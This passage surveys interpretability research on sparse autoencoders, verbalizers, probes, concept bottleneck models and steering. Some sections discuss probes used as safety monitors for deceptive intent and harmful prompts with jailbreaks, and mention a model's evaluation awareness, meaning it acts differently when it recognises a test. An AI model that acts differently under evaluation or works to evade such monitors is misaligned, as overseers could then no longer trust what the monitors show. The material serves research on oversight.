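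Dingeto (2026, *Train the Model, Not the Reader*) reached a similar result by changing 1,517 specific claims one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. The 2% figure is a lower bound, because the test also missed most cases in which the activation was known to contain the topic. In small artificial settings where the truth was known, Dingeto also found private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. A separately trained reconstructor could not use most of them. The larger autoencoders show little sign of such codes. When Denamganaï had an outside model reword explanations without changing their meaning, reconstruction typically changed very little.

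### Improving the explanations

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether explanations help with tasks that resemble an audit. They asked the language model Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age, the period of a book or a writer's native language. For almost every phrasing of the question, the model answered more accurately from explanations of its own activations than from the text itself, so the activations contained information that the model did not use well when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so explanations can add less on these tasks when the model is more capable.

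In another test, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and checked whether the answer changed. An AI judge then had to tell from an explanation whether the mark had caused the mistake.

Bazzani and Mossing made three changes to the method. They gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, added a summary of activations from earlier in the text, and briefly rewarded true claims at the end of training. This reward made claims about the text substantially more accurate, but using it throughout training made the explanations vague. Together, the changes improved results on most of the evaluations. They did not help with the misleading marks, possibly because activations contain little information about what a model would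 have done otherwise. If so, the method would be less useful for counterfactual reasoning.

Longer training did not reliably help either. Every evaluation improved during the first 100 training steps, but explanations later became worse at revealing a book's period and the techniques behind mathematical answers, even though reconstruction kept improving. As with sparse autoencoders, a better reconstruction score does not guarantee a more useful explanation.

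The verbalizer also writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over longer stretches. This made it easier to detect invented information that ran through a whole passage, but harder to find a secret word visible mainly at the start of an answer.

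Dingeto proposes changing the model under study instead of the verbalizer. Dingeto trains small linear predictors alongside the model to keep chosen content decodable, so that an independent probe can check an explanation's claims. In a language model with 160 million parameters, the probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without this training. When Dingeto added false claims to explanations while keeping the reconstruction score high, the rates were 95% with the training and 51% without it. The check covers only content that researchers choose before training, so it again requires the list of concepts that natural language autoencoders were meant to avoid.

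## Whether concepts help people monitor models and correct errors

A readable concept has little practical value if a simpler tool does the same job. Researchers have therefore compared concepts with simpler tools on tasks with measurable results, such as detecting harmful requests, correcting wrong predictions or removing bias from a classifier.

### Probes against sparse autoencoders

Researchers can monitor a model for a known property by training a probe on labelled examples, using either the model's raw activations or the entries of a sparse autoencoder as input. They had good reason to expect the entries to work better. If one entry already represents the property, training only has to pick out that entry, which should take fewer examples and make the probe less likely to learn accidental patterns.

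Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. They recorded the activations of the language model Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. For the sparse autoencoder probes, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 autoencoder entries whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. They compared these probes with five standard kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

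If researchers try many methods and report the best test result, some methods will look good by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used separate validation data to pick the best method for each task, once with sparse autoencoder probes included and once without. With plenty of training data, they picked a sparse autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than without these probes. The probes didn't help when there were few examples, when one class was rare, or when the researchers deliberately made some labels wrong, and they often did worse on unfamiliar kinds of text.

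One of these failures occurred in a task about recognising the phrase "living room". A single entry scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. A user would not learn this from a description such as "mentions of living rooms".

In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and others reported a slight advantage for sparse autoencoders, using each entry's highest activation anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that their own version, which used the last token, beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. Using the highest activation instead raised this to 19.6% in a test on 60 datasets. The figure fell to 8.7% when they also let the ordinary probes draw on the whole text, by learning how much weight to give each token, so much of the apparent advantage had come from comparing against probes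 that couldn't do this.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025 on a task closer to safety work, detecting whether a user's prompt has a harmful aim. Some harmful prompts contained a jailbreak, text meant to make the model comply. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, for example because they asked how many words a dangerous request contained. The final test used jailbreaks and types of misleading harmless prompt that were absent from training.

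A linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on the new data. A single dictionary entry could not fit the training examples. About 20 entries could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also lost 0.04 to 0.05 on the new data when given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder had discarded some relevant information. Smith and colleagues also consider another explanation, that "harmful intent" is not a simple combination of a few concepts in the model.

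Work from 2026 has not overturned these findings. On eight text classification tasks, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports the same average score, 92.21, for sparse autoencoder probes and for probes on raw activations. A slower method that computes the active entries separately for each input scored 92.38. These differences are tiny, and the paper attaches a corrigendum to the comparison. Some other studies have favoured sparse autoencoders, but according to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), their results need not contradict the negative ones, because the studies differ in how they combine tokens, which entries they select and what they compare sparse autoencoders with.

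Probes need labelled examples, but people may have very few examples of the behaviour that worries them most. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from between 1 and 10 positive examples. Compared with using equal numbers of positive and negative examples, adding many negative ones (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) raised the average AUC of the best probes by 0.045 and 0.055 respectively. On the spam task, adding one positive example written by a language model for each real one helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but adding 10 or 20 for each real one reduced performance. Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that spam is a simple concept and that success here does not guarantee success with complex misbehaviour.

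Probes also take little extra compute to run, because they reuse activations that the model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers have turned probes from diagnostic tools into safety monitors, which often detect deceptive intent earlier than classifiers that read the text. On present evidence, a labelled probe is therefore the better choice for a property that someone can name and give examples of.

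### Finding what nobody had labelled

Discovered concepts are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues looked at the entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, and one seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have told the two groups apart by detecting punctuation. The team removed this and other accidental differences, which probably improved the linear probes too. They were not sure they would have noticed the problem without these entries.

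Kantamneni and colleagues found two similar faults. In a collection of human and AI-written texts, an entry for punctuation separated the two groups well because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one entry often conflicted with the labels, and in those cases the label was often wrong. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000.

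The researchers then found both faults using an ordinary probe. For the AI-written texts, they ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. Discovered concepts still had some advantages, since tools for browsing them already exist and the concepts can separate clues that a probe combines. The CoLA entry also did considerably better than the ordinary probe on the mislabelled sentences, probably because the probe had learned from the wrong labels.

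The evaluation awareness of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is not clear evidence that disentangled concepts help people monitor models. Once someone suspected it, they could test for it with a simple method, the steering vector in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which needed only two contrasting prompts. The Russian answers of Claude Opus 4.6 are a better example, because researchers had not suspected the faulty training data behind them.

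### Which concept to check first

A radiologist correcting individual cases can't recheck every finding on every X-ray, so she needs to know where a check is most likely to help. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) starts with the concept most likely to change the answer. In the illustrative formula for the knee grade, *s*/3 + *l*/2 + *m*/2, *s* is the average spur grade and *l* and *m* are the narrowing on the two sides. Correcting the narrowing on one side by one grade changes the answer by half a grade, while correcting the average spur grade by one changes it by a third of a grade and requires four readings. If the network is equally unsure of both, she should check the narrowing first.

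To measure the value of such checks, Skirzyński and colleagues generated images of robots that belong to one of two invented types. Seven visible features, such as the shape of the head, determine the type according to a rule that the researchers know but the model doesn't. An ordinary network identified 88% of the robots correctly. A concept bottleneck model with all seven concepts achieved the following accuracy:

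| Source of corrections | No checks | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert, right 80% of the time | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model, right about 80% of the time | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

One well-chosen check gave almost all of the benefit. With the fallible expert, further checks then reduced accuracy, presumably because the expert replaced some correct predictions with wrong ones.

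The language model was about as accurate as the expert overall, but its corrections made the results slightly worse. Its mistakes were mainly about whether the robot had knees, which it could only guess. The bottleneck model could not detect knees either, so this concept needed correcting most often. When the researchers swapped only the expert's and the language model's answers about knees, the language model's corrections improved the results and the expert's did not.

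A concept that the network detects badly can therefore be the most valuable one to keep. The researchers also trained a version in which a plausible-looking constraint made the model ignore knees. This version was more accurate before any corrections, but correcting every concept raised its accuracy by only 1 to 2 percentage points, instead of about 8.

Corrections also cannot supply a concept that is missing from the list. In another test, the list named only the six foot shapes that occurred in training, while 40% of the test robots had other foot shapes. Even with every listed concept corrected, the bottleneck model reached 85.7%, below the ordinary network's 88%.

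The outcome was worse when an AI model had labelled the concepts. In a label-free bottleneck with labels from CLIP, setting every concept to its true value reduced accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Rounding the model's own concept predictions to yes or no had a similar effect, even though it changed none of the answers. The exact size of each prediction had carried extra information, which any correction erased. Skirzyński and colleagues saw the same drop on two real datasets. Another type of model, which represents each concept by a vector, lost almost no accuracy, but corrections did not improve it either.

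### What each check costs

When a model handles routine work, the time people spend on checks reduces what the model saves. Skirzyński and colleagues studied this with images of completed Sudoku boards, which are valid if every row, column and block contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. That makes 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. The model decides a board only when it is confident enough to be right on 99% of the boards it decides, and otherwise asks a person to check some of the concepts. The researchers define

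work saved = share of boards decided − average share of concepts checked per board

With clear images, the standard bottleneck model decided 79.8% of the boards without human help. When a person checked up to three concepts on each remaining board, the share of all boards decided rose to 84.0%. Subtracting 2.1 percentage points for the effort of checking leaves 81.9% of the work saved. Checking every concept raised the share decided to 88.5%, but the deduction for checking grew to 14 points, so the saving fell to 74.5%.

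| Type of bottleneck model | No checks | Up to 3 concepts | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.8% | 81.9% | 74.5% |
| A vector for each concept | 72.5% | 80.5% | 86.1% |
| A probability distribution for each concept | 79.5% | 80.3% | 80.5% |
| Concepts and answer learned jointly | 53.1% | 67.1% | 58.0% |

In two of the four models, checking every concept saved less work than checking up to three, but in the model with vectors it saved more. The two drops could be due to chance, because the results varied widely between training runs, with standard errors of up to 14 points for the last column. All four models did far better than an ordinary network, which was confident enough to decide only 2.6% of the boards.

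Part of the waste comes from the learned last step, which combines the concepts. In every model except the one with vectors, between 38% and 49% of the boards passed to a person remained undecided after all 27 checks. The last step's predictions were still uncertain for boards that broke only a few rules. A fixed rule that rejects any board with a violation would have settled them.

Small detection errors also add up when an answer depends on many concepts. If each of 27 concepts is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, 24% of boards have at least one error, and at 3%, 56% do. The researchers saw a similar change when they made the handwriting hard to read, and the standard model's saving without checks fell from 79.8% to 58.8%. They expect these results to apply to tasks like checking forms, where many conditions must hold at once, but note that their simplified tasks may overstate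 the savings on real data.

### When correcting some concepts makes the answer worse

Correcting a concept to its true value can make a model's answer worse. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, study bottleneck models with an extra channel, the residual, which carries information that the listed concepts leave out. When a person corrects a concept, the residual keeps its old value.

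Suppose a model computes a grade by adding its predicted spur value to the residual. It often misses small spurs, and training has made the residual compensate by adding 1 when it does. For a knee with a small spur that the model misses, it computes 0 + 1 = 1, which is correct. If a radiologist then corrects the spur value from 0 to 1, the model computes 1 + 1 = 2, because it counts the spur twice.

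Partial corrections can also do harm without a residual. In the knee formula above, if the average spur grade is 3 and the true narrowing is 1 on both sides, the correct grade is 2. If the network predicts narrowing of 2 on the outer side and 0 on the inner side, the errors cancel and the grade is still 2. Correcting only the inner side raises the grade to 2.5, and correcting both sides returns it to 2. Errors that cancel in this way make partial correction raise the average loss only if they often occur together. More generally, a partial correction can create a combination of values that never appeared in training.

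Verghese and colleagues prove that the harm can be arbitrarily large even when a model comes arbitrarily close to meeting the conditions Espinosa Zarlenga proposed for harmless leakage. They then measured harm on the bird photographs, using 80 lists of 50 attributes and correcting the attributes in 512 random orders. For models with no special training, correcting all 50 attributes increased the average loss by 0.0198. The increase tended to be larger when the list left out more of the information needed to identify the species.

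An existing remedy trains the model to do well once all its concepts are correct. This removed the harm at the end of the process, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss still rose above its starting value at some point along the way. The researchers therefore added a penalty for every step that makes things worse:

penalty = max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, while the models' accuracy stayed at about 78%. The 91.2% figure includes orders with even a tiny rise in average loss. The largest rise along the way averaged only 0.0054 without the new penalty and 0.0004 with it. People would also not check concepts in a random order, so the risk in practice depends on the order they choose.

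### Removing irrelevant concepts from a classifier

People can also correct the model itself, so that it stops making a certain kind of mistake. Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, developed a method called SHIFT for classifiers that rely on the wrong information. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each entry of a sparse autoencoder contributes to the classifier's accuracy, and keep the most important entries.
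2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each entry and the words it promotes, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant entries to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the original data.

The researchers tested SHIFT on a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels did not determine whether the classifier should use profession or gender. On balanced test data, the classifier identified the profession correctly only 61.9% of the time. SHIFT found 67 entries that were important to the classifier, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant to the task, including some that promoted words associated with women.

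| Classifier | Correct profession | Accuracy for the worst of four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| With 55 entries removed | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| With 55 entries removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

The groups are male and female professors and male and female nurses. Without any additional labels, SHIFT almost matched a classifier trained on balanced data. Selecting entries by the researchers' judgement gave 88.5%, the same as selecting 55 entries with the help of gender labels. The researchers could not apply SHIFT to single neurons, because almost none were interpretable.

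However, this test turned out to be easy. The forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* describes a much simpler solution, which is to delete pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies before training. The resulting classifier was 93.7% accurate overall and 89.2% for the worst group. Removing only the 10 entries SHIFT had found at the model's input raised accuracy to 85.6%. SHIFT may therefore have worked here mainly by deleting gendered words, and might fail when no short list of words identifies the unwanted concept. A commenter accepted this criticism but pointed out that deleting words requires already knowing about the bias, while SHIFT can reveal one nobody had noticed.

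### Steering against prompting

People may also want a model to express a concept more strongly. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to do this. Steering adds the concept's direction to the activations, prompting asks for the concept in the prompt, and finetuning trains the model further on examples. The comparison used 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma models. A language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was.

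The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is pulled toward the lowest one. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 ÷ (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. A rating of 0 on any measure makes the overall score 0, so a method gains nothing by forcing "Golden Gate Bridge" into a text that no longer answers the question.

Prompting scored best, followed by finetuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive, although the concepts came from the autoencoders' own lists. A simple method that uses labelled texts did better. Researchers average the activations for texts with the concept and for texts without it, then use the difference between the two averages as the direction. This method was also among the best at detecting concepts, where it again beat the sparse autoencoders. Wu and colleagues' new method, which learns a direction for both tasks from labelled examples, came close to prompting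 and finetuning.

Poor descriptions may explain part of the result. Steering with a wrongly described entry will fail to produce the described concept, even if the entry has a consistent effect. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used labelled data to select and describe the entries. Sparse autoencoders then came close to LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains few parameters, on the same benchmark. The dictionaries therefore contain directions that work well for steering, but people need labels to find them.

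### Whether people catch more errors

All these benefits depend on what people do with the concepts. A radiologist, for example, has to notice which finding the model got wrong and know its true value. Koh and colleagues took their corrections from recorded labels, and Skirzyński and colleagues simulated their experts. Neither team compared people who saw the concepts with people who saw only the model's answer.

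A simulated expert is a poor substitute for such a comparison. In the robot task, the expert achieved 42% of the improvement possible with perfect corrections, while the language model achieved only 11% because its mistakes fell on the concept that most needed correcting. Radiologists probably also make most of their mistakes on findings that are hard to see, and the network may be wrong about the same findings. If so, the radiologists' corrections would help less than their average accuracy suggests.

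The researchers themselves made the decisions in SHIFT and in the discovery of the dataset faults, and in SHIFT they had built the gender bias into the data. Their success shows that specialists can recognise a fault from discovered concepts, but not how often other users would do so, or how often those users would remove something the classifier needs.

Labelled concepts work well for monitoring known properties. They also work well for correcting single cases if the list of concepts covers the task and the corrections are accurate. But in Skirzyński and colleagues' tests, correcting concepts labelled by AI models usually lowered accuracy. Discovered concepts have helped researchers find faults in data and remove a bias from a classifier, although simpler methods could do the same once someone knew what to look for.

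## Whether one concept can be changed while the others stay fixed

A radiologist using a concept bottleneck model can test a counterfactual, such as what grade a knee would have received with a normal joint space, by overwriting that concept's value and leaving the others unchanged. In an ordinary network, researchers have to edit the input or shift the activations along a direction, and either method may change several concepts at once.

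### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, gave this question a precise form. For a classifier *f*, an image *I* and a concept *C* that is either present (1) or absent (0), they define

causal concept effect = E[*f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 1)] − E[*f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 0)]

Here E is an average over images, and do(*C* = 1) means putting the concept into every image, whether or not it was already there, without changing the other concepts. A correlation compares images that already contain the concept with images that don't, and the two groups may differ in other ways too.

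The researchers demonstrated the difference with a network that distinguishes vertical from horizontal bars. In the training images, 90% of the vertical bars were green and 90% of the horizontal ones were red. Suppose both kinds are equally common and the network always outputs 1 for vertical and 0 for horizontal. Its average output is 0.9 for green bars and 0.1 for red ones, a difference of 0.8. But recolouring a bar doesn't change the output, so the causal effect of colour is 0. The network they trained did learn to ignore colour, but TCAV, a widely used method that measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept's direction, gave colour the highest possible score, 1.0.

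Most concepts are harder to edit than the colour of a bar. Measuring how much a "doctor" classifier depends on gender would require replacing every man in the photographs with a woman in the same clothes and pose. Goyal and colleagues approximated such edits with a variational autoencoder that generates pairs of images differing in one concept. They warn that it can learn the correlations in the data and add cars when the intended edit is to add bicycles.

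### Counterfactual texts

People can write counterfactuals that are hard to generate automatically. For *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers rewrote restaurant reviews to change one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keep the rest the same. This expanded 2,299 original reviews into a collection of 15,089 texts, and five people rated each text from 1 to 5 stars. In a simplified example, replacing "excellent lobster" with "terrible lobster" lowers a review from 4 stars to 2.

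The researchers then trained BERT, a language model, to predict the ratings and measured its response to the same edits:

| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Rise in people's rating | Rise in the model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The model ranked the aspects in the same order as people but gave more weight to service and ambiance. An explanation of the model should use the effect of service on the model, 1.42, rather than its effect on readers, 0.98.

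Abraham and colleagues used these measured effects to test how well explanation methods, including TCAV, predict how an edit would change the model's output. Almost all of the methods did worse than a simple baseline, which finds another real review with the desired combination of aspects and compares the model's outputs for the two reviews. The baseline had an advantage because it was given the change the edit would make and used predicted labels for all four aspects, while several of the other methods had neither.

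Human edits only approximate what a reviewer would have written if the meal had been different. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) therefore generates texts from a causal graph that specifies which concepts influence others. The graph and random noise determine the concepts, and a language model writes a matching text, such as a CV. To create a counterfactual, the researchers change one concept, use the same noise to recompute every concept that depends on it, and have the language model write the text again.

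Here, "everything else the same" instead means that the noise stays fixed while other concepts may change. Suppose a degree adds 1 point to an applicant's score directly and also leads to work experience worth 0.5 points. The effect of the degree is 1 point if experience stays fixed and 1.5 points if experience changes with it, and either can be a reasonable answer depending on the question.

Matching each text with a similar one from the same dataset again worked best in these tests, although it left much room for improvement. Toker and colleagues also found that some language models, such as GPT-4o, barely responded to changes in demographic concepts such as race. They suggest the developers trained the models to avoid this kind of bias.

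### When two directions overlap

Researchers can steer the network along a concept's direction instead of editing the input. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) studied such directions using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. Beards and neckties often occur together in pictures of men, so the directions learned for them overlap.

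Suppose the cosine between the two directions is 0.6. In two dimensions, the necktie direction could be **t** = (1, 0) and the beard direction **b** = (0.6, 0.8). Adding **t** to the activations raises the reading along **b** by **t** · **b** = 0.6, so a unit push towards "necktie" is also a push of 0.6 towards "beard". To prevent this, one can subtract the part of **t** that lies along **b** and restore the length to 1:

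**t**′ = (**t** − 0.6**b**) ÷ 0.8 = (0.8, −0.6)

Now **t**′ · **b** = 0, so a push along **t**′ leaves the beard reading unchanged. But a push of length 1 raises the original necktie reading by only 0.8, so raising it by 1 takes a push of length 1.25.

Erogullari and colleagues adjust all the directions together. They start from a loss that measures how well each direction fits its labelled examples, and add a penalty on the squared cosines between directions:

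loss = fit loss + α × Σ cos²(**d**ᵢ, **d**ⱼ)

This made the directions almost perfectly perpendicular, while their average ability to separate images with and without a concept fell only slightly. Detection improved for "pale skin" and worsened most for "young". If α is too large, the penalty outweighs the fit, and the directions become perpendicular but no longer match the concepts.

The new perpendicular directions allowed cleaner edits. When the researchers steered an image generator along the original necktie direction, it also added mustaches and eyeglasses to the example faces. The perpendicular direction added the necktie with much less other change.

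They also tested removing the timestamp concept. They printed a timestamp on 40% of the photographs of blond people and on 0.5% of the others, so that a classifier for blond hair learned to rely on it. A white box appeared in half of the photographs with a timestamp and in a tenth of those without. Removing the original timestamp direction from the activations made the classifier slightly better on photographs with a timestamp but considerably worse on those without. When they removed the perpendicular direction instead, the classifier did well on both.

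The timestamp and the box were linked only because the researchers had placed them together, but other overlaps reflect real relationships. The CelebA directions for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" overlap, and a smile does raise the cheeks and often opens the mouth. A "smiling" direction perpendicular to the other two would represent a smile that leaves the cheeks and mouth as they were. Researchers cannot tell from the cosine alone which kind of overlap they have, so someone has to decide which ones to remove. The method lets researchers give chosen pairs more or less weight in the penalty.

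### Changing one fact about a city

Perpendicular directions don't guarantee separate effects on the output, because later layers can mix them again. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests edits by checking what the language model Llama2-7B writes after each one. Its dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes.

To test a direction or group of directions that supposedly represents "continent", they give the model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of". They then replace only that part of the activations with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. If the edit works, the model answers "Asia". With the same edit, the prompt "People in Paris speak" should still lead to "French". This gives two scores:

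- **Cause** is the share of cases in which the edited attribute takes its new value.
- **Iso**, short for isolation, is the share in which the other attributes keep their old values.

The overall score is the average of how often an edit changes the target attribute and how often it preserves the others. For example, an edit that changes the continent in 80% of cases and preserves the other attributes in 60% scores 70%.

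| Method | Unfamiliar entities | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Directions trained only to change the target | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Directions trained also to preserve the rest | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The best method is trained directly to change one concept while keeping the others fixed, using examples of the answers the edited model should give. It still could not separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. The same pairs were difficult for all five methods that used labelled data.

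Concepts that are closely related in the world are not always the hardest to separate. The best method could largely separate a city's country from its continent, even though the country determines the continent, but it could not separate latitude from longitude, which are much less closely related. Huang and colleagues note that latitude and longitude are numbers of the same form, which may be why the model represents them together. A high isolation score also requires the model to give impossible combinations of answers. If an edit changes Paris's country to Japan, the model must still place Paris in Europe, and it loses points for changing the continent to Asia, even though that is a sensible inference.

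### Side effects of steering

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, asked whether concepts that look separate in the activations can also be changed separately. They generated more than 380,000 sentences with four known concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as science or news). They could set how strongly two concepts were correlated, for example by making most sentences about science positive. They then trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

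By the usual measures, the concepts looked well separated. Most dictionary entries predicted only one concept, although capturing a concept fully generally took about ten. Ordinary probes identified the concepts better than the autoencoders did until the correlation reached about 0.9.

The researchers then steered the entry most closely correlated with each concept value, such as "science", and used probes on the last layer to measure the effects. They define

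selectivity = change in the target ÷ sum of changes in values of other concepts

with all changes counted as positive. If steering "science" changes its reading by 2 and the readings for other concepts by a total of 4, selectivity is 0.5. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the autoencoder, the language model and the correlation, so the side effects together typically outweighed the intended effect. A few entries did better, and the most selective one reached 1.29. The sum also covers up to nine other values, and each side effect was on average smaller than the change in the target.

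Correlated examples do not seem to be the main cause, since side effects were widespread even at a correlation of 0.1. But the researchers controlled only the data for the autoencoders. The language models had learned from ordinary text, which contains its own correlations.

Steering two entries together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between entries were not the cause either. Each entry affects several concepts by itself, but predictably, so it may be possible to cancel the side effects. If one entry raises "science" by 3 and "positive" by 1, and another raises only "positive" by 2, then adding the first and subtracting half of the second should change "science" alone. Mueller and colleagues did not test this, and their results come from simple artificial sentences and probe readings, not from text the models wrote.

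### Which entries change the answer

Entries with the same apparent meaning can also have different effects. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic described two dictionary entries that both responded to the word "green" and promoted words for green. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one entry changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing. The second entry fed into later entries for software colour codes. When they asked about the code for green, suppressing this second entry changed the answer to the code for blue.

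The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.7 rank similar-looking entries by how likely each was to change an answer. They scored the position of the right entry from 0 for first to 1 for last, so random ordering would average 0.5. When Claude saw only the texts that activated each entry most strongly, the score was 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the words each entry promotes and the later entries it connects to improved the score to 0.355. The test included only ten groups of entries, but it suggests that the usual way of naming an entry reveals little about what changing it does.

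Some entries support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, rather than representing a concept. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) distinguish these from entries tied to fixed information, such as a city's country. They removed each entry in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next words changed.

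A model's performance on a task can depend on entries for operations. In one task, the model had to find a label for a group of words using examples in the prompt. Removing nine entries reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other similarly active entries left it at 93.6% on average. But an entry's effect depends on the content it operates on. Copying "apple" and copying "car" raise the scores of different words, so no single direction in the output corresponds to "copying". Of 239 entries selected for operations, only three changed the output in one consistent direction.

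Such consistency was also rare among entries for facts about cities, appearing in 25 of the 10,632 with enough data. Between 14% and 36% of these entries, depending on the autoencoder, had effects with some simpler structure, usually involving several directions. Removing an entry for France might favour another country in one sentence and another language in the next. An average effect like the one Goyal and colleagues define can therefore be a poor guide to what an edit will do in a particular case.

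### Concepts that cannot vary alone

A more basic objection is that some counterfactuals make no sense. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may fail when concepts exclude one another. An aircraft cannot climb and dive at once, so nobody can switch on "dive" during a climb while holding "climb" fixed.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats mutually exclusive concepts as a group whose probabilities must add up to 1. If a user sets "dive" to 1, "climb" has to fall to 0, and both changes express the same fact.

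Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, include "climb" and "dive" among the concepts for a network that flies a simulated aircraft. They train the network so that the concepts' separate contributions add up to its output, which allows each contribution to be measured. Another part of the training loss inserts an active version of an absent concept and penalises any change in the output. This is reasonable for "climb" during a dive, but the penalty applies to every absent concept, including the attributes of birds in another of their tests. If training reduced the penalty to zero, a user who added a yellow belly to see its effect would find no change in the output.

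Concepts can also depend on one another without being mutually exclusive, as smiling and an open mouth do. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) addresses the objection by building such dependencies into the model as a causal graph, so that changing one concept updates only the concepts it influences. If the graph has an arrow from "smiling" to "mouth open", switching on "smiling" makes an open mouth more likely, but switching on "mouth open" does not create a smile, since people also open their mouths to speak. In tests with true concept values, this design needed fewer corrections to improve the predictions of concepts further along the graph.

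*Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead learns a graph of relations between concepts and spreads a change to neighbouring ones. This also made corrections more effective, but that does not show that the relations are causal. When a user corrects a mistake, a correlation is useful in both directions. Learning that the mouth is open is evidence that the person pictured may be smiling, so the model should update both predictions. If the user instead asks what would happen if the mouth were open, the same update gives the wrong answer. A model therefore needs to treat corrections and counterfactuals differently, even when the user enters the same number into the same unit.

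The causal reply also depends on the right graph. When no true graph is available, *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* uses one generated by an automated pipeline. If that graph reverses the arrow between "smiling" and "mouth open", opening the mouth will produce a smile, and the user will see a plausible but false counterfactual.

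## Whether a concept must carry only its own meaning

A false causal graph misleads users about how concepts affect one another. A single concept can also mislead them, if its value contains more than its name suggests. Suppose four equally common bird species differ only in wing colour and beak shape, and a concept bottleneck model gives them these scores for "black wings":

| Species | Black wings | Hooked beak | Score for "black wings" |
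|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 0.9 |
| B | yes | no | 0.6 |
| C | no | yes | 0.4 |
| D | no | no | 0.1 |

Suppose a score above 0.5 means "black wings", and this reading is correct for every bird. The next layer can still use the difference between scores of 0.9 and 0.6 to tell species A from species B. In this example of leakage, the answer depends on information about the beak carried by the score, while the user sees only a concept about wings.

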